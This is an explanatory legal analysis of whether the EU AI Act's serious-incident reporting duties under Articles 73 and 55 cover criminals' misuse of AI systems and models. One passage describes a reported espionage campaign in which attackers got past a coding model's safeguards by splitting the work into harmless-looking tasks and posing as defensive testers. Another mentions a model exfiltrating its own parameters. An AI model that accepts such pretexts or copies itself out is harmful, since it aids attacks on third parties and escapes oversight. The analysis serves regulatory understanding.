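# Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act, and whether it covers malicious use

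## What do the two reporting duties require, and of whom?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. Much of it works like product-safety law, giving companies that sell AI duties that grow with the risk of what they sell. Two provisions require such companies to report serious incidents to public authorities. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning systems for products or uses that the Act lists as risky, such as medical devices or recruitment. Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name.

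A company may see a customer using its model to defraud pensioners or break into a hospital's network. Whether the Act requires the company to tell an EU authority depends on what it sells, what harm the customer's conduct led to, and the date. The date matters because one of the two duties does not yet have any practical effect. Neither article mentions criminals, and seeing a crime is not enough by itself to trigger a report.

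### Systems and models

The Act distinguishes between models and systems. A model is the trained network, and it becomes part of a system once someone adds what people need to use it, such as an interface. OpenAI, for example, provides both the GPT models and ChatGPT, the system that runs on them, and has separate duties in each role.

A general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks. The Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose capabilities are among the most advanced. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The duties are meant to address large-scale harm, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, offensive hacking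 and loss of control as examples. Recital 114, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, extends the duties to models inside a system or product, so they still apply if a provider sells its model only as part of a chatbot. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints the recital in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*.

An AI system can qualify as high-risk under Article 6 by two routes. It can be a product that EU product law requires an outside body to assess, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be intended for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation.

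A general chatbot is normally not high-risk, because its provider offers it for writing, searching and answering questions, none of which is on the list. A customer who uses the chatbot to rank job applicants has chosen a high-risk purpose, and may then take over the provider's duties for that system under Article 25, as DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) explains.

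That usual answer has become less certain. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses, its intended purpose would include those uses and the whole system would count as high-risk. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service would not help a provider whose marketing promotes them. DLA Piper reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed tools, and notes that many providers advertise theirs for human resources and public-sector work. The guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. If the Court agreed with paragraph 12, however, some chatbot makers would have to report under Article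 73 as well as Article 55.

Even on that broad reading, a system does not become high-risk because a criminal uses it. Fraud and hacking are not among the uses in Annex III, and the draft guidelines distinguish a system's intended use from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. The provider's own description of the product determines whether it is high-risk before any criminal uses it. Whether Article 73 covers the misuse of a system that is already high-risk is a separate question.

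### What counts as a serious incident

Both duties use the same term. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is any "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that results in one of four harms, whether directly or indirectly:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, in its management or its operation;
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
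- (d) serious harm to property or to the environment.

The definition contains no condition about intent and includes indirect consequences, so it could cover harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system's help. But one of the four harms must actually occur. A customer who asks for help with a burglary and then gives up has not caused a serious incident. Money lost to fraud is not listed separately, so it would have to qualify as serious harm to property or involve a breach of fundamental-rights law. The Act also doesn't define "incident", which causes much of the disagreement about malicious use.

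### Article 73: high-risk systems

The provider of a high-risk system on the EU market must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices such products, in the Member State where the incident occurred. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an annotated copy of the provision from a non-profit organisation, gives the timing rules in full. They have two parts. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. Separately, there is an outer limit, which runs from the day on which someone becomes aware of the incident:

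- 15 days in the ordinary case;
- 10 days if a person has died, with a report due as soon as the provider or deployer suspects that the system was a cause;
- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several Member States.

Under the article, the time limit starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system in a professional activity. If a power company learns on Monday that an AI system has helped to bring down part of its network, the two days may be nearly over before the provider hears of it. To report on time, the provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

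Article 26(5) also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead. Someone who uses a chatbot privately is not a deployer and has no such duty.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authorities and tell them before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters in cases of misuse, where a company would probably want to change its filters right away. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately. For breaches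 of fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights.

Article 73 requires some providers to report only harm (c), the breach of fundamental-rights obligations. This limit applies to providers of Annex III systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, and to providers of AI in medical devices. A death caused by an AI medical device would instead be reported under the rules for medical devices.

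The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, changed where some providers of high-risk systems must report. Under the new Article 75(1a), which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. This covers most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also covers systems within the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU has designated under its Digital Services Act. The exceptions include critical infrastructure and products under the EU product laws that the Act lists. If a company's chatbot runs on its own model, any report under either duty therefore goes to the AI Office.

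### Article 55: the most capable models

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible measures to correct them. Providers must report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days and has no separate rules for deaths or for incomplete first reports. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 sets deadlines in days for the companies that follow it.

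This article applies to a provider of such a model whatever the customer's purpose, even if that purpose is criminal. The provider must also keep track of incidents before it can report them, so a provider that never looked for any could hardly comply by having nothing to report.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as something that happens with an AI *system*, but Article 55 binds providers of *models*. Recital 115 partly bridges this gap, since under it providers should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A recital cannot create a duty, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles, and this one expressly includes what people do with a model.

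Providers must file these reports through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission published a template for the reports on 4 November 2025. The Act required guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not issue a draft until that September and had not published a final version by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

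| | Article 73 | Article 55(1)(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk |
| To whom | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred; for some systems, the AI Office | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Link to the AI | Causal link, or its reasonable likelihood | No test in the article; recital 115 refers to the model's development or use as the cause |
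| Time limit | Immediately, and within 2, 10 or 15 days of awareness | "Without undue delay" |
| Further steps | Investigation, risk assessment, corrective action | Tracking and documentation; the report includes possible corrective measures |

### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

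On the wording alone, Article 73 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Life Institute also gives this date, but Pinsent Masons, a law firm, counted incident reporting among the high-risk rules that lawmakers had agreed to delay.

In practice the article does not yet bind anyone. It applies to providers of high-risk systems, and a system becomes high-risk only through Article 6, which is in Section 1 of Chapter III and so does not apply yet. Even if authorities could use Article 6 early as a description of a category, the amended Article 111(2) would still exempt providers of the systems on sale today. Where a high-risk system was on the market before Chapter III applies, the Act binds its provider only if the design changes significantly from that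 date onwards. The phrase "date of application of Chapter III" is imprecise, because other sections of the chapter already apply, but recital 39 of the Omnibus ties the grace period to the "relevant provisions", which can only sensibly mean the postponed ones.

Article 73 will thus have no practical effect before 2 December 2027. Even then, it will not apply to an older system whose design stays the same, and the provider may keep selling new units of it. Older systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus postponed the deployer's duty in Article 26(5) outright, because that duty is in Section 3 of Chapter III.

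Article 55 is therefore the only one of the two duties that a company can breach in December 2026. It has applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The office can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

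The European Commission plans to start with technical talks with providers and to use its formal powers, including fines, only where talks are not sufficient, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office has already used the mildest of these powers. On 24 August 2026 it sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions about Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

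## Does Article 73 cover deliberate misuse of a high-risk system?

Article 73 does not settle whether a deliberate act can be a serious incident. The most detailed official interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, released for consultation on 26 September 2025. It has 67 paragraphs but no section on attacks or criminal users. Providers have to infer the answer from four paragraphs on definitions and causation, which support different answers.

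### What the draft guidance requires

The Act does not define "incident". In paragraph 8, the European Commission describes one as a "not planned/programmed deviation in the characteristics of performance". On that description, something has to go wrong with the system itself. The examples in paragraph 12 all fit: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. If a system works perfectly when a criminal uses it, it is hard to identify any deviation.

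Paragraph 8 also cites a wider definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development or use of an AI system results in actual harm, so a crime committed with a working system would count. The Commission wants to align its reporting rules with the OECD's "wherever possible", but it does not explain which definition prevails.

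Under paragraph 10, a system malfunctions if a function does not perform as intended, or if the system falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. This applies to the intended purpose and to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a provider cannot dismiss a failure just because the user strayed from the instructions in a way the provider could have expected.

Under the causation test in paragraph 13, an incident or malfunction is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Indirect causation is enough. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on that reading and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. A human decision between the system and the harm therefore does not break the causal link. But none of the paragraph's examples, including this one, involves someone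 who intends the harm.

Under paragraph 14, however, causation should count only on two conditions. The way someone uses the system must match "its intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the cause must not be "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". The "and" in the first condition presumably means "or", since no use can be both intended and a misuse. For crimes, the second condition matters more, and it depends mostly on what "unexpected" means.

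### Can a crime be reasonably foreseeable?

Article 3(13) of the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition is not limited to innocent or careless users, so it can include fraud, sabotage and discrimination, which are human behaviour and often predictable.

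Other parts of the Act support this broad reading. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse, and Article 15 requires them to make their systems resilient against outsiders who try to alter how the systems behave. A provider that had to design its product to withstand a certain attack can hardly call that attack unexpected. Paragraph 14 would then exclude only uses that nobody could have foreseen.

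There is also a case for a narrower reading. The concept comes from product-safety law, where the usual example is a person using a screwdriver as a chisel, which may be foolish but isn't malicious. Paragraph 14 mentions wrong use alongside users' errors. If every imaginable crime counted as foreseeable, the exclusion would cover almost nothing. Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate and take corrective action, which makes most sense when the product is at fault.

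The broad reading fits the Act's text better. The definition has no exception for bad intent, and Commission guidance cannot add one. The worry about imaginable crimes is fair, but recital 65 of the Act suggests a limit by tying foreseeable misuse to behaviour that is readily predictable given the particular system's characteristics. A provider would have to expect crimes that are readily predictable for its own product, such as biased filtering with a hiring tool, but not crime in general.

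### An outsider manipulates a power grid

Two hypothetical cases show how much these choices matter. Both involve clearly high-risk systems, since the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives safety components of critical infrastructure and CV-sorting software as examples.

The first case concerns load shedding, which means cutting off some customers when electricity demand exceeds supply so that the rest of the network stays up. Suppose an AI system chooses which customers to cut off, and an intruder feeds it false readings that cause it to shut down a whole district unnecessarily. The sudden switching ruins a substation, and a patient who depends on a ventilator at home dies.

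This attack meets most of the tests in the draft. Neither the provider nor the grid company planned the shutdown, the system did not perform as intended, and the district would have kept its power without the wrong decision. Paragraph 14 excludes wrong use by "system-users", but this is not much of an obstacle because the user here is the grid company, not the intruder, and the company was using the system for its intended purpose.

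The answer is less clear if the intruder steals an operator's password and orders the cut. The system then carries out what looks like a valid instruction, so there may be no malfunction. The intruder might also have been able to order the cut from an ordinary control panel, in which case the AI made no difference to the harm. A provider would probably need days to tell these situations apart from the logs.

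The harm must also qualify. In paragraph 21, the European Commission sets a high bar for calling a disruption of critical infrastructure irreversible. Its examples include permanent loss of a substation that would take years to replace and loss of essential records that nobody can reliably reconstruct. A blackout that ends after six hours would not qualify, however many people it affected. If the provider still cannot tell whether the damage is irreversible when the two-day limit expires, it should send an initial report anyway. The patient's death would count separately.

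### Sectors that already report

On the Commission's reading, however, the provider would not have to report any of these harms under Article 73. The reason is the exception in Article 73(9), which leaves providers with equivalent duties under other EU law only fundamental-rights breaches to report. In paragraphs 56 to 63 the European Commission applies this exception to three laws:

- NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, under which essential and important entities send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that;
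- the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER), under which critical entities report significant disruptions of essential services within 24 hours;
- the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), under which financial companies report major computer-related incidents.

Electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure all come under NIS2 and CER. For AI systems in those sectors, the draft limits Article 73 reporting to fundamental-rights violations. The grid company would still have to report the attack under NIS2, whose definition of an incident covers any event that compromises data or services, deliberate or not. But the operator sends that report to a cybersecurity authority. The market surveillance authority, which can order changes to the AI system, might not receive any report.

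The remaining reporting duty can look arbitrary. In the draft's example, a load-shedding system repeatedly cuts power to poor areas because it uses a proxy for household income. If an intruder tampered with the system to produce the same pattern, the provider would arguably have to report it, but it would not have to report an intruder who blacked out rich and poor areas alike. DORA has a similar effect in finance. A bank's provider would not report a fraudster who tricks a credit-scoring system into approving loans, but would report a model that rejects applicants from minority neighbourhoods because of their postcode.

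The Commission's reading also seems to go further than the Act allows, because the draft applies Article 73(9) where the *sector* has equivalent duties, while the article requires the *provider* to have them. A software company that sells a load-shedding system to a grid operator may not itself be subject to NIS2 or CER, in which case the wording of the article would require it to make a full report.

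The draft is not consistent on this point either. Paragraph 18 covers a provider that learns that its AI system caused a severe disruption and that a customer has reported the disruption under NIS2. If the disruption is irreversible, the event "should also be considered a serious incident" under the AI Act. Paragraph 60 would then exempt the provider from reporting it, at least for the infrastructure uses listed in Annex III. The two paragraphs can be reconciled if paragraph 18 is only about classification, but classifying an event as a serious incident has little point if nobody has to report it.

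The Commission itself may be undecided. Its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, the questionnaire that accompanied the draft, asked whether the duties under NIS2, CER, DORA, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Cyber Resilience Act are "always", "sometimes" or "never" equivalent to those under Article 73.

### An employer excludes an ethnic group

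In the second case, an employer deliberately sets a recruitment tool to reject applicants from one ethnic group, for instance by marking down certain surnames. The exception for other reporting laws does not affect this case, because breaches of fundamental-rights obligations remain reportable under it.

The European Commission's draft lists a recruitment system that "excludes candidates based on ethnicity or gender" among its examples of reportable infringements. The example sets no condition about why the system does this, but the fuller version in paragraph 13 concerns an employer that relies on a tool which is itself biased. If an employer deliberately uses the tool to discriminate, the bias is the employer's and the tool works as configured, so it is difficult to find an unplanned deviation under paragraph 8. There could still be a malfunction under paragraph 10 if the provider's documentation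 promised that the tool would detect or block discriminatory settings and it failed to do so. This has the odd result that a provider could reduce what it has to report by promising less in its documentation.

Causation is also open to dispute, since a bigoted employer could reject the applications by hand. That argument is weaker when there are thousands of applicants. The words "in its concrete form" also support a finding of causation, because without the tool the employer might not have rejected the same people, or nearly as many.

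Under paragraph 14 the employer, unlike the intruder, is a user of the system, and its use is certainly wrong. But that use may not be unexpected, because discrimination is one of the main reasons the Act lists recruitment as high-risk. Arguably, there is not even misuse in the technical sense, because the employer is using the tool for its intended purpose of sorting applicants, although illegally. The better view is that paragraph 14 does not exclude the case.

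One employer's hiring round might still be too small to report. Under paragraph 26, only infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights "on a large scale" should be reportable. The Act contains no such threshold. The Commission acknowledges that infringement is the only one of the four harms that the Act does not require to be "serious", but argues that a duty to report serious incidents implies some filter.

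The draft gives deployers 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident, but this deployer would be reporting its own offence, so the provider is more likely to hear from a rejected applicant or a journalist, or to notice the pattern in its own monitoring. The provider's time limit would normally start only then.

If the Commission adopted the draft unchanged, a provider might have to report an employer's discriminatory use of its system but not an attack that cuts off a city's power.

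### What the consultation asked for

The consultation, which ran until 7 November 2025, gave respondents little opportunity to raise malicious use. The European Commission asked about the examples of indirect causation in paragraph 13 and then about widespread infringements, but not about paragraph 14. Anyone who wanted to discuss misuse had to submit it as a "use case" of up to 1,000 characters.

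The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and other financial firms, did not take up the subject. AFME's *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) does, however, include several requests that would affect it:

- **Causation.** AFME finds the combination of "likely to be causal" and indirect causation confusing without numerical criteria, and asks for clarification. A numerical test would be especially hard to apply to crimes, because it would require an estimate of what the criminal would have done without the AI.
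- **Thresholds.** It wants objective criteria for "large scale", similar to the draft's rule that property damage should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price to count as serious.
- **Double reporting.** It asks for a "report once" principle, and considers DORA, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act "always" equivalent to Article 73. It would extend the exception even to fundamental-rights breaches that the GDPR covers.
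- **Changes to the system.** AFME wants providers to have to tell the authorities before altering a system only if the change may significantly affect an investigation, since responding to an incident usually involves software updates.

The last request is reasonable for attacks, where a delay in closing a security hole could let the intruder back in. The argument about the GDPR is weaker, because the article AFME cites requires reports only of personal data breaches, such as leaks or unauthorised access. Rejecting job applicants because of their surnames is not such a breach, so under "report once" it could go unreported.

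The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents software companies, argued more generally against excessive reporting. In BSA's *EU* (2025), a press statement on its response, its policy manager Hadrien Valembois warned that reporting every minor problem would make the system "noisy, costly, and less capable of spotting the serious incidents". BSA wants reports only on genuinely serious harms, and no overlap with the GDPR, NIS2 or the Cyber Resilience Act. The statement does not mention misuse.

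The draft partly answers this. The European Commission lists early warning as the first purpose of Article 73, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns in high-risk systems. A pattern of misuse may consist of many cases that each look minor, such as dozens of small employers using the same filter, and a high threshold would hide it. But the Commission accepts the concern about volume, and its "large scale" test provides much of what BSA wants.

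The AI Accountability Lab, a research group outside industry, also responded. Because the form allowed only 500 characters for most objections, Pandit (2025) published an expanded version of the group's answers as *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance*.

### Still a draft

The Commission had planned to develop the guidance "in the course of 2026", according to a text reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but no final version appears to have been published by early December.

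The Commission has therefore neither confirmed nor dropped paragraph 14. The draft is unfinished, with several lists that end in "[…]" and a sentence in paragraph 46 that breaks off after a colon, so the Commission may well rewrite paragraph 14. Replacing "wrong, unexpected use" with a sentence on whether deliberate misuse counts would remove much of the uncertainty.

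## Does Article 55 cover criminals' use of a general-purpose model?

Article 55 requires model providers to report serious incidents, but the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 leaves this gap open, because paragraph 4 says the guidance does not cover the Article 55 duty. The draft's exclusion of "unexpected use" therefore does not directly apply to reports about models. It could still influence them, because Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, advises companies that fall under both duties to align their reporting processes where possible.

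The European Commission gives its answer in paragraph 103 of its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025. The paragraph begins with a category that is not in the Act, "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". These include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of the model's parameters, in which a thief or the model itself copies them out of the company's storage. Such a breach counts even if it leads to none of the four harms in Article 3(49). For everything else, the paragraph applies the Act's definition to models, so an incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose model is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of those harms.

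The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A provider that reads the Act more narrowly may have to defend its reading in court.

The fields in the November 2025 reporting template follow the information required by Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template helps a provider that has decided to report, but it is less useful for the harder decision of whether a crime requires a report.

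### Who has signed the Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Only its Safety and Security chapter deals with serious incidents, and that chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models have systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

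Signing the Code is voluntary and changes how a company proves that it complies with Article 55, but not the duty itself. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the Member States, have judged the Code adequate for proving compliance. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Other providers must show that they comply in other ways, such as by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. Meta is therefore free to ignore the Code's deadlines, but it would need to explain why a slower report was still "without undue delay".

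Signatories could also be found in breach of the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### What Commitment 9 requires

Commitment 9 first requires signatories to find out about incidents. They must review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, customers and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the company or the authorities, and consider the methods that the Code suggests for monitoring a model after release. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) includes bug bounties, user feedback, and monitoring violations of usage restrictions and the resulting incidents among these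 methods.

The first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It must also describe the company's response and any action that it recommends to the authorities. A company that lacks some of this information records the gap and reports anyway. The deadline depends on what the model's involvement led to:

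- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

Three of these periods match those in Article 73, but the five-day category has no counterpart there. The starting point also differs, because under the Code time runs from the day the company learns that its *model* was involved. If a company reads about a cyberattack and learns only months later that the attackers used its model, the period starts on the later date. The company does not need proof of causation, however, since a suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" is enough.

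Until an incident is resolved, the company must send an updated report at least every four weeks. An incident is resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, and a final report is due within 60 days of that. By then the company must have added any connected patterns from its monitoring and a root cause analysis, which covers the inputs and outputs involved and any failure or circumvention of its safeguards. It must keep the records for at least five years. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* remarks that one would expect the template to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

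Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the Code's recitals. This matters when the incident is a crime, because the company reporting it may also be disclosing that its safeguards failed. act legal compares the principle to data-breach notifications under the GDPR, but doubts whether it will hold in practice.

### The case for covering crimes

Recital 115 of the Act treats the use of a model, separately from its development, as a possible cause of a serious incident, and does not limit this to lawful use. In the Code's glossary, the use of a model means use by the signatory "or other actors", which includes criminals.

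Several parts of Commitment 9 would make little sense if it excluded crimes. It refers to police reports, which are more likely to reveal crimes than software faults, and to violations of usage restrictions, which are usually deliberate. It also requires the root cause analysis to cover circumvention of safeguards, which implies that some reportable incidents involve an adversary, because people circumvent safeguards on purpose.

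The Code also requires signatories to assess four specified risks, two of which directly concern malicious use. One is that a model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks easier, and the other is that it enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. Both descriptions mention lower barriers for "malicious actors". It would be strange if a company had to assess the risk of an AI-assisted attack before release but didn't have to report one that killed somebody.

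### The case against

Where the Code uses a term that Article 3 of the Act defines, such as "serious incident", the Act's definition prevails. Under that definition, an incident or malfunctioning must lead to one of the four harms, and a company could argue that nothing malfunctions when a model writes a persuasive letter for a fraudster. The list of risks that companies must assess does not refute this argument, because a duty to assess a risk does not automatically make every instance of it reportable.

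If a criminal has tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, the company's position is weaker, because the safeguards did not work as intended. But requiring a malfunction would then favour companies with few safeguards, since they have fewer that could fail.

The five-day category is also ambiguous. The guidelines refer to breaches related to the model "or its physical infrastructure", which suggests attacks on the provider, such as the theft of its model. They justify the category partly by the provider's duty to secure its model under Article 55(1)(d), which fits the same reading. However, they also cite the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55(1)(b), and those risks include attacks committed with a model. The Code's wording favours this wider reading, since its deadline applies if the "involvement of their model" led to the breach, which describes hacking with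 a model better than stealing one.

A company could still object that a breach without any of the four harms is not a serious incident under the Act, regardless of the Code and the guidelines. The Commission could reply that the Act's definition covers only systems and so allows a wider definition for models. Only the Court of Justice could settle the dispute.

The limit is clearer for near misses, which the Code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss does not require its own incident report. Data on near misses belong in a report only as part of a pattern that the signatory can reasonably connect to an actual serious incident. Signatories must still take near misses into account when they identify risks, and near misses that suggest unacceptable risks can oblige them to reassess their safety framework. If they then update the framework,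 the AI Office receives the new version within five business days.

On balance, the Act's text supports reporting deliberate crimes that lead to one of the four harms. The definition has no exception for intent, and the recital names use of the model as a cause. The legal argument for reporting cyberattacks that cause none of those harms is weaker, but given the guidelines, a signatory that did not report them would be taking a risk.

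### Four cases

The table applies two readings. On the broad reading, deliberate use of a working model can cause a serious incident, and the five-day category includes attacks committed with a model. On the narrow reading, a serious incident occurs only if the model malfunctions and one of the four harms follows.

| Case | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to help with a weapon | No report; at most a near miss | No report |
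| AI-run espionage campaign | Report within five days if the breach is serious | Report only if one of the four harms followed |
| Ransomware leads to a death in hospital | Report within 10 days, or sooner if a shorter deadline also applies | Report if safeguards failed and this contributed to the death |
| Fraud with many small losses | Report within 15 days if the losses together count as serious harm | Probably no report |

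A user who asks for help with a nerve agent and gets a refusal has caused no harm with the model. The request may not even count as a "near miss" if it was never likely to lead to harm. The company may have excellent reasons to call the police, but Article 55 does not require it to tell the AI Office. It would have to report if the user got the instructions from the same model under a different pretext and then hurt someone. The refused request would then be part of the chain of events in the report.

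Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It had detected the activity in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. To get past the safeguards, they split the operation into tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign, with humans making only a few key decisions.

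Even on the narrow reading, the model arguably malfunctioned, because the attackers got it to do work that its safeguards should have prevented. Harm is harder to establish, because stolen secrets are not obviously serious harm to property. Anthropic also did not disclose whether the intruders took personal data in a way that infringed EU law, or whether any victim was in the EU.

Anthropic said it had banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities, but it did not name them. It is not publicly known whether the AI Office received a report. Confidentiality rules cover what providers send to the office, so the office's silence does not show whether it received one.

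Article 55 may also not have applied yet to the model the attackers used, because models released before 2 August 2025 have a grace period. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, so an upgrade released after the cut-off date can share the original's grace period. Anthropic had signed the Code, but the AI Office had no enforcement powers at the time.

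The hospital case is the strongest case for reporting. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write ransomware, the hospital loses access to its records, and a patient dies because treatment is delayed. Death is one of the four harms, and indirect causation is enough. The company could argue that the criminal would have managed without AI. That may be true if the malware was simple, but it is much less plausible if the attacker could not program. If the attack also disrupted critical infrastructure seriously and irreversibly, the two-day deadline would apply. In practice, the main obstacle is likely to be that the company does not know its model was involved, since ransomware does not normally contain evidence of which model helped to write it.

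Fraud is harder to classify. A gang that uses a model to take €40 each from 50,000 people makes €2 million, but no single victim has clearly suffered serious harm to property. The Act does not specify whether a provider should add up the losses. The Code lets companies combine similar serious incidents in one report, but each must already be a serious incident, so small losses do not qualify just because they are reported together. Adding up the losses would suit the purpose of Article 55, which is to address harm at scale, but a company could reasonably argue that it does not have to.

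### What companies and campaigners asked for

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, noted that measures might need to distinguish between intentional and unintentional risks. Incident reporting was Commitment II.12 in that draft, which had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, compared with 10 in the final chapter.

The main change concerned near misses. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft objected to obligations to "keep track of, document, and report" them. It argued that the Act covers only confirmed incidents and that the scope of "near-misses" was unclear, and it asked that any further reporting be voluntary. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economics ministry on 8 April 2025, according to its lobby-register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung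 harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024). Microsoft got much of what it wanted, although the final text keeps near misses as supporting data in reports on actual incidents.

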